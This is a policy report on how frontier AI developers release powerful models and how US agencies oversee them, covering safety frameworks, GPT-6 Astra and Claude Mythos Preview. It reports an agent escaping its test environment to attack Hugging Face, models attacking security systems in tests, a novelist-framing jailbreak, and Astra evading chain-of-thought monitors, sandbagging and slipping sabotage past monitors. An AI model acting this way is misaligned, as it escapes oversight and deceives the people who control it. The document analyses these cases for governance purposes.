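# Frontier AI companies' responsibility when releasing powerful new models, and what the US government expects of them

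## Frontier models, how they are released, and which US bodies are involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means one model can write prose, answer questions about medicine or law, write computer code and, when used as an agent, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models are familiar examples. The company that trains a frontier model, its developer, also decides how to release it: when people outside the company get access, which people get it, and with what protections.

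Outsiders have a stake in that decision because many of a frontier model's skills are dual-use, meaning they serve harmful ends as readily as good ones. If a model can find a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital's engineers can use it to repair the flaw and an extortionist can use it to break in. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) sharply criticizes how Washington has reviewed new models, but grants that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies that way for decades.

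Today's leading AI model will probably look ordinary in a year or two, so any rule for frontier models has to define which models it covers. In Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump directed officials to base that definition on cyber capability alone. Under the order, a "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the government sets through a classified process. A model with alarming knowledge of pathogens but only moderate hacking ability would not be covered.

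### From training to release

Developers first train a model, using computers to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are in effect a large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Biden administration officials called weights "the most essential part of an AI system" in a 2023 fact sheet, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy texts, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

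During and after training, the developer's staff test what the model can do. They might have it try to break into a mock company network, or ask it to troubleshoot a dangerous laboratory procedure. Internal deployment often follows, in which the developer's employees use the model for tasks such as writing code before anyone outside has seen it. The developer may then give access to a few trusted partners, usually organisations that can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have anything comparable. General access comes next, through an app or a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. These steps can overlap, and a developer can skip some. Widening access gradually, with a new decision at each step, is usually called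 staged release.

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still withdraw access. It can halt a training run, take a model away from its own staff, or cut off a partner. Even a model with millions of users runs on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, so the developer can add a safeguard overnight or switch the model off. According to De Mooy, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026.

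Switching off a model does not undo what it has already done, though. An attacker still has any malicious code the model wrote. A model can also cause harm before release. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Federal guidance from October 2026 therefore calls for a decision well before the public launch. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three agencies advise developers to carry out a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to proceed only when the company's leadership is satisfied with the risk.

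A developer that misjudges a hosted model can correct the mistake once it notices, but nobody can recall published weights. Once strangers have copied the file, the developer can only take down its download page. It cannot see how people use the copies or repair faults in them. Filters that ran on the developer's servers do not protect the copies, and a skilled user can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. Theft causes the same loss of control, so the signatories of the 2023 commitments promised to protect unreleased weights against outsiders and disloyal staff. Permanence also benefits people who depend on the model, because no order or change of company policy can cut them off, as Anthropic's customers were for nineteen days.

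### Safeguards and the terms around them

Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a released model and stop the model from acting outside its instructions. If a user asks for a program that locks a company's files for ransom, training should lead the model to refuse. If it doesn't refuse, a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, should block the exchange. A jailbreak is a way around these measures. For example, the same user might try again by posing as a novelist whose villain needs working ransomware. If the user then receives the code, the jailbreak has succeeded.

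Developers use capability thresholds to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, that call for stronger protection once a model reaches them. For example, a developer might decide to release a model only to vetted security teams if it can break into well-defended networks without human help. A developer's safety framework is its published policy for models in general, containing the thresholds and its promises about what it will do at each. A system card is the developer's report on a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. A reader might learn from one that the model completed a third of a set of simulated break-ins, and that the developer added a classifier as a result. The developer writes both documents, and the system card provides some of the evidence on whether it kept the framework's promises for that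 model.

### The federal bodies

No US agency licenses frontier models. A clause in Trump's June order bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Six bodies still have a part in releases, though their powers are very unequal.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main point of contact for developers. In September 2026 Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", ordered federal agencies to use his preferred term, so CAISI's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations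 of dangerous capabilities, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements for testing before and after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. Its findings can warn users about such a model, but published weights cannot be recalled.

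CAISI can test only what developers choose to show it, and it is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre then had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring the centre money and standing.

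The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, handles classified testing. Under the June order, its director decides which models count as covered frontier models after consulting other officials. The law firm Linklaters (2026) warns that developers may not know where the threshold lies until the NSA has ruled on their model. The agency seems to want a broader role, judging by the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The deputy director would not tell DiMolfetta which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme.

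The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, works on cyber defense. It can issue Binding Operational Directives, which govern how civilian federal agencies secure their own computer systems. These directives do not bind AI developers directly, but Linklaters notes that they are routinely written into the contracts of companies that sell to the government. CISA also receives the cyber-incident reports required by law. Under the October guidance, developers should follow up with a voluntary report to CAISI and the NSA when an AI agent has taken significant actions that nobody instructed.

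The strongest federal power used on a frontier model in 2026 was export control, which is run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau decides which technology may leave the country and who abroad may have it, and most of its AI work concerns chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows the range of what Commerce can do. The department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. In November it issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, the register of foreign parties that need a special licence to receive controlled US goods. The order that shut down Anthropic's models applied the same kind of power to a model. Executive Order 14409 does not prevent another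 shutdown like this, because its clause against mandatory licensing limits only its own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves each department's existing legal authority.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act if a company told the public one thing about a model's safety and did another. It does not test models or approve releases. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a member of the newest of the six bodies, the White House AI task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

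The task force coordinates and advises. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that at its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that started a 120-day clock and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. It also plans a system for developers to alert the government to breaches and jailbreaks, and a committee to coordinate the FTC, the Justice Department and other enforcement agencies, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It is doubtful that the task force can make a company do anything. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, written just after the launch, found nothing giving the group a role in enforcing the safety accord that AI companies had signed days earlier.

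### A short chronology

- In July 2023 seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and public reporting.
- In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order that imposed testing and reporting duties on developers, now on file as defunct in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.
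- In January 2025 Trump revoked it.
- In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company itself considered too dangerous for public release, as Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, recalls.
- On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.
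- On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight that, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes, creates no new regulatory requirements.
- On 3 December 2026 the task force and the signatories set dates for it, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives as 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards and a first meeting of each company's board committee.

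Cameron reads the June order as a major shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The shift was more in attention than in legal force, since companies could choose whether to participate. Biden had imposed the only general federal duties on developers in this sequence, and they lasted about fifteen months before a new president ended them with a signature. Linklaters points out that Trump's ban on mandatory preclearance is just as easy to revise.

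### Four questions

The labels "voluntary" and "binding" hide a good deal of what separates these measures from one another. Four questions bring it out.

1. Who sets the standard? It may be the developer in its own safety framework, an agency working in secret, or a legislature in a public statute.
2. Who checks? A company's own staff can do it, or an external auditor whom the company hires, or a government tester with access to the model.
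3. What follows a breach? The range runs from bad publicity, through the loss of government business, to a fine or an order to shut the model down.
4. Can the company withdraw? After the 2024 election, the reporters behind FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked 16 signatories of the Biden-era commitments whether they still stood by them. Only some of the companies explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

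On paper, any company can decline to take part, because Executive Order 14409 contains no penalty for declining. But De Mooy suspects that the companies took part because they thought resisting would hurt them more than complying, a judgement they made in the same weeks that the government had shut down one developer's models.

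## What responsible release asks of a developer

Responsible release covers several separate duties, and a company can carry out one well while neglecting another. Most of these duties already appear in companies' own policies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared those policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found recurring promises, such as testing models at their full ability and halting development when protections are not ready.

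### The duties and how a developer can fail them

A developer first has to find out what its model can do. A model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor tools or a clumsy prompt, and an attacker with months to spare will find skills that a hurried tester missed. Developers therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported a mild failure of this kind, in which some tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. Skipping tests for a danger that the developer had reason to suspect would be a grave failure. Testers also need to learn what the model tends to do unprompted, because an agent can do damage without a malicious user, for example by breaking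 into a server to finish its assigned task.

Developers also need to decide, before the results arrive, which results would stop a release. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent heavily on it and wants to launch, and it can explain away almost any bad result. A developer fails here if it sets no threshold, sets one so vague that no result could cross it, or moves it when a model comes close. Developers can revise a threshold, since the early ones were partly guesses, but a developer that does so shortly before deciding whether to release a borderline model needs to give a reason that outsiders can examine.

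The safeguards then have to match the model's ability. A filter adequate for a model that writes clumsy malware may be useless for one that can break into a bank. Safeguards fail if a moderately skilled user can get past them, or if they guard only one route. Training a model to refuse does little good once a thief has copied the weights. Excessive caution has drawbacks too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that restricting the hacking skills of its model GPT-6 Astra would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

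Outsiders cannot judge any of this unless the developer tells them. Some findings are too dangerous to publish, so a developer can meet its duty to disclose while giving the government more detail than the public. It fails if it leaves out a finding that would have changed a reasonable reader's view of the risk, or if it tells people too late for them to act.

After release, users will try things that no tester thought of, so the developer has to watch for these uses and respond to misuse. It needs the technical means to restrict or withdraw the model, and the willingness to lose revenue by doing so. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer do either, so it has to be much surer beforehand that the model is safe.

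A developer that releases an untested model has failed in its duties even if nobody is hurt, and the same is true of the other duties here, whereas negligence law generally requires an injury. A developer that tested thoroughly may have done everything it owed even if a jailbreak nobody foresaw later defeats its safeguards, provided it reacts quickly.

### How companies turn the duties into rules

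Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in what a threshold can stop.

OpenAI's framework has the simplest structure. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model must meet the same test during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff advises on which safeguards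 are enough, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI's written policy used to be stricter. Before April 2025, it barred the release of any model that OpenAI rated above "medium" risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) recall in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The newer rule allows the release of a dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough, so its strictness depends on what counts as "enough". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the change, criticizes OpenAI for never specifying how sure it had to be and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

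Anthropic has moved further from fixed rules. In February 2026 it dropped its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally.

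| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon (CB-1): the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep its current "ASL-3" protections or stronger ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
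| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2): the model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same argument to a higher standard, covering well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a widely trusted model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
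| Automated research: the model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, and publish results with outside review | A strong argument that neither state-backed users, nor company insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

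ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a package of measures that includes classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the weights.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must do an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It may redact trade secrets or dangerous details, but must disclose that each redaction exists. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi identifies flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. That seems right, because Anthropic must report and explain, but few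 results would oblige it to hold a model back.

The table has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic tests for hacking ability and applies classifiers to it, but a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber and meet the government's definition of a covered frontier model without its hacking ability crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, they cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration of AI research. The framework also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. An internal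 governance body must find the case adequate before general release. OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from its own list of severe risks five months earlier, so the same ability to manipulate people could delay a model's release at Google DeepMind without triggering any formal threshold at OpenAI.

These frameworks go beyond legal compliance. OpenAI keeps a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for obligations such as those under the European Union's AI Act, and Anthropic addresses California's statutory definitions in separate documents. A company can therefore change much of its safety framework while its legal obligations stay the same.

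### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might be its first to reach the Critical level for cyber under the company's rules. It announced the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that level.

A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention. The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

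OpenAI acted before it had settled the question. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, added monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) cites a White House official who said the company had told the administration about the delay voluntarily. OpenAI also delayed training, stopping some reinforcement learning (a stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores) for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause, the evidence on Astra and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so the pause cannot be attributed to Astra's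 threshold alone.

Meanwhile, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. These are especially convincing evidence, because Astra could hardly have memorised flaws that nobody had published. In tests led by human experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a malicious page. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared that the model met the Critical threshold.

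The company then had to protect against malicious users directing Astra to attack a target, and against Astra attacking one without being told to.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's refusals, so the other safeguards matter a good deal. Classifiers screen what the model doesn't refuse, OpenAI places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky, and only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking functions at first. *Path to Astra* does not report how often an attacker would get past all these safeguards together, which is the figure most relevant to the danger.

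OpenAI guarded against unauthorised action with training and with monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and can stop a task midway. It also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which testers gave each model very hard hacking exercises to see whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

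That result is less reassuring because OpenAI reported a problem with the monitors two days later, on the day of release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers instructed it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors. OpenAI says this happened largely because testers asked for it, and that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both points are fair, but the monitors exist in case the evidence of good behaviour is wrong, and a model that can hide its reasoning weakens both the monitors and that evidence.

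Judged against the duties, OpenAI did well on testing and disclosure. It published facts that made its own product look worse, and it slowed down before it was certain. It was less well prepared. The company had defined Critical long before Astra, but the 2025 critique had already pointed out that it had not worked out what to do when a model reached that level. OpenAI designed much of its response in the 27 days between its warning and the release. On 18 August it said it would rewrite the framework, but it made the release decision under the existing one. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

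After Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) amended the model's system card on 22 September because it had changed some of its alignment tests, and again a week later to cover "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. A new product can call for a new assessment even if the model's weights haven't changed, because a model that acts around the clock poses different risks from one that answers questions. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It was also holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

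### Anthropic's judgements on chemical and biological weapons

Astra's abilities left little doubt about whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has faced harder decisions about models that come near a threshold without clearly crossing it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, partly because it judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. It therefore gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

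This comparison depends on the judgement about the earlier model, which was uncertain. In the system card for Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic found that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A model can give that much help and still fall below the threshold because of how Anthropic words it. Until May 2026, CB-2 covered models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Since 26 May, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the design and deployment of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. There is a decent case for the new wording, since what counts as significant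 help is open to dispute and a shortage of specialists may be what stops most groups. But replacing an expert takes more ability than assisting one, and Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5, released the following month, is uncomfortably close to the old threshold.

Crossing CB-2 would not have stopped the release. Under its own plan, Anthropic would have had to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. The heavier demands, such as security strong enough to defeat well-funded thieves, are in its recommendations for the industry as a whole.

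Outsiders have started to examine these decisions. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR assessed the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that a later model also fell short of CB-2. It noted that the finding depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of was an RNA sequence design task introduced in May. Evaluations that rely on scarce experts may well be the most realistic, but they are slow to repeat for each new model and hard for outsiders to reproduce.

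### May a company judge its own model?

In all these cases the company that built the model also decided whether it was safe enough. The practical argument for this is that the developer knows how it trained the model, has access months before anyone else, can test it with the safeguards off, and can change it overnight. CAISI, the federal centre that might decide instead, is small and depends on developers' cooperation.

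The argument against letting developers judge their own models is that they stand to profit from the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that OpenAI's safety group can recommend a delay, but management makes the final decision. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing unusually well on Astra, but objects that the company set the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and did the assessment itself. On this view, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how its Critical level compares with another developer's levels. Even an honest company could be wrong about its own model, and the public would have little to check its assessment against.

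Companies can reply that they have built checks into the process. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. These checks make it harder to hide a risk, but they do less to prevent the company from misjudging one. The annual reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right result. Anthropic must commission an outside review of the risk assessment itself only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the published report has significant redactions. Opus 5 did not cross that threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can ask for a review at other times.

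Self-assessment is easiest to defend when someone else can check the evidence. OpenAI reported Astra's two zero-days to the software's maintainers, who can check whether the flaws are real. Nobody can check in the same way whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimised a risk, or whether Anthropic's argument for a model's safety is "strong". Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that third parties would ideally decide whose arguments are adequate. The case for self-assessment is therefore reasonably strong for gathering evidence but weak for making the final judgment about risk.

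### Does only the added risk count?

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help people to write ransomware, but that three models already on the market do so equally well. It might argue that:

1. A release is only as harmful as the difference it makes.
2. Criminals who want this help can already get it elsewhere.
3. So this release makes little difference, and needs little extra protection.

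The first step is a sensible way to measure consequences, and it's hard to see why a developer should have to withhold what every search engine already provides. The second step is often weaker than it looks. If the models already available have good safeguards, a new one without them makes a large difference. Attackers also need only one model that works, so each additional model gives them another set of safeguards to try to bypass.

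Even when both steps are true, the argument goes wrong if every developer uses it. If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, together they raise it by a full point. Yet each developer can truthfully say that it added almost nothing, because it compares its release with a baseline that already includes the earlier ones.

One way to prevent this is to use a fixed baseline. In a footnote to the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing what a team could do with the model to what it could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023. That way, a model can't fall below the threshold merely because a rival released a similarly capable one first.

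When deciding whether to release a model, however, Anthropic does allow marginal arguments under certain conditions. If it thinks that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and releases one partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the existing risk. These conditions make it harder to use the argument quietly, but Anthropic could still use it to justify one release after another.

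### Does a rival's carelessness change what a developer owes?

Both companies leave open the possibility of changing their safety requirements in response to a competitor's release. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

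Anthropic argues more broadly that the danger to society depends on all developers together, so the world could end up less safe if a careful company pauses while others continue. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

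This argument can justify continuing to develop a model, but it is a much weaker justification for releasing one with poor protection. If a competitor sells a model without a classifier against bioweapons, a developer that removes its own classifier protects no one from the competitor's model and gives attackers a second one to use. The duties to find out what a model can do, tell the truth about it and monitor how people use it are also far less burdensome than a pause, and a rival's conduct gives a developer little reason to drop them.

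A developer's responsibilities can also grow because of what its rivals do. Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is under control, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay its own models until it does. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument for safety or no longer believes its lead is significant. "Highly capable" here means past the automated-research threshold, so neither promise would have applied to Opus 5. Both promises also depend on knowing what competitors are doing in private. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information, and a company that wants to proceed can usually cite some uncertainty about its rivals as a reason to do so.

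GovAI still thinks, on balance, that being honest about these constraints is better than keeping promises a company won't follow. That is a good argument against empty promises, but if a developer loosens its rules whenever its rivals do, its rivals can justify doing the same, and then no company's framework restrains it. GovAI accepts that the effect of Anthropic's change depends partly on how other companies react. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading company can delay a model while its competitors continue, but a delay of a few months cannot show whether a company that waited longer would lose the influence Anthropic fears losing.

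## Releasing a model in stages or to selected users

A developer that isn't ready to give everyone a new model can release it in stages, starting with a few people or with a weaker version. OpenAI made the method well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a version about a twelfth of the size in February, two larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own copy, which OpenAI could not delay.

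Staged release now covers several kinds of restriction. A developer can give the complete model to only a few organisations. It can offer the public a weaker version that lacks the worrying ability, as with the early GPT-2 releases. It can host the model for the public and publish the weights later or never. It can also let everyone use the model but unlock particular abilities only for people it has vetted. Vetted access has become the usual choice for hacking skills, because most customers want help with ordinary programming and few need a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system).

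### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Fortune (2026) reported that these organisations could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. The aim was to fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

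Independent evidence for the restriction came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May AISI reported six successes in ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model was also the first to complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, again in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six successes on the corporate network could be chance. But even three in ten is alarming, because an attacker who fails can often try again.

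The simulated networks had no security monitoring and nobody defending them, so the results are evidence only about poorly defended networks, not about whether the model could break into a well-guarded bank. The results also don't explain why Mythos Preview needed tighter restrictions than its closest rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That model took over the same network in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI had launched it more widely. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, point out that GPT-5.5's launch brought no cyber catastrophe. That counts against the most alarming predictions, though GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and a few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare disasters.

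A better reason for treating the two models differently is that Mythos Preview was especially good at writing exploits. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites two new academic benchmarks on which Mythos Preview outperformed the other models tested. Anthropic had supported the development of both benchmarks.

By the time of that update, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a new version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

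Anthropic's figures for open-source software are more complete and less encouraging. It scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

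The number of patches is low partly because the industry's convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Using Claude Security, a scanning tool that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, they patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So the shortage was mainly of people to check and repair flaws, and a model that is better at finding flaws does little to reduce that shortage.

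On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The new group covered power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had barely included. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

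### One model with two levels of safeguards

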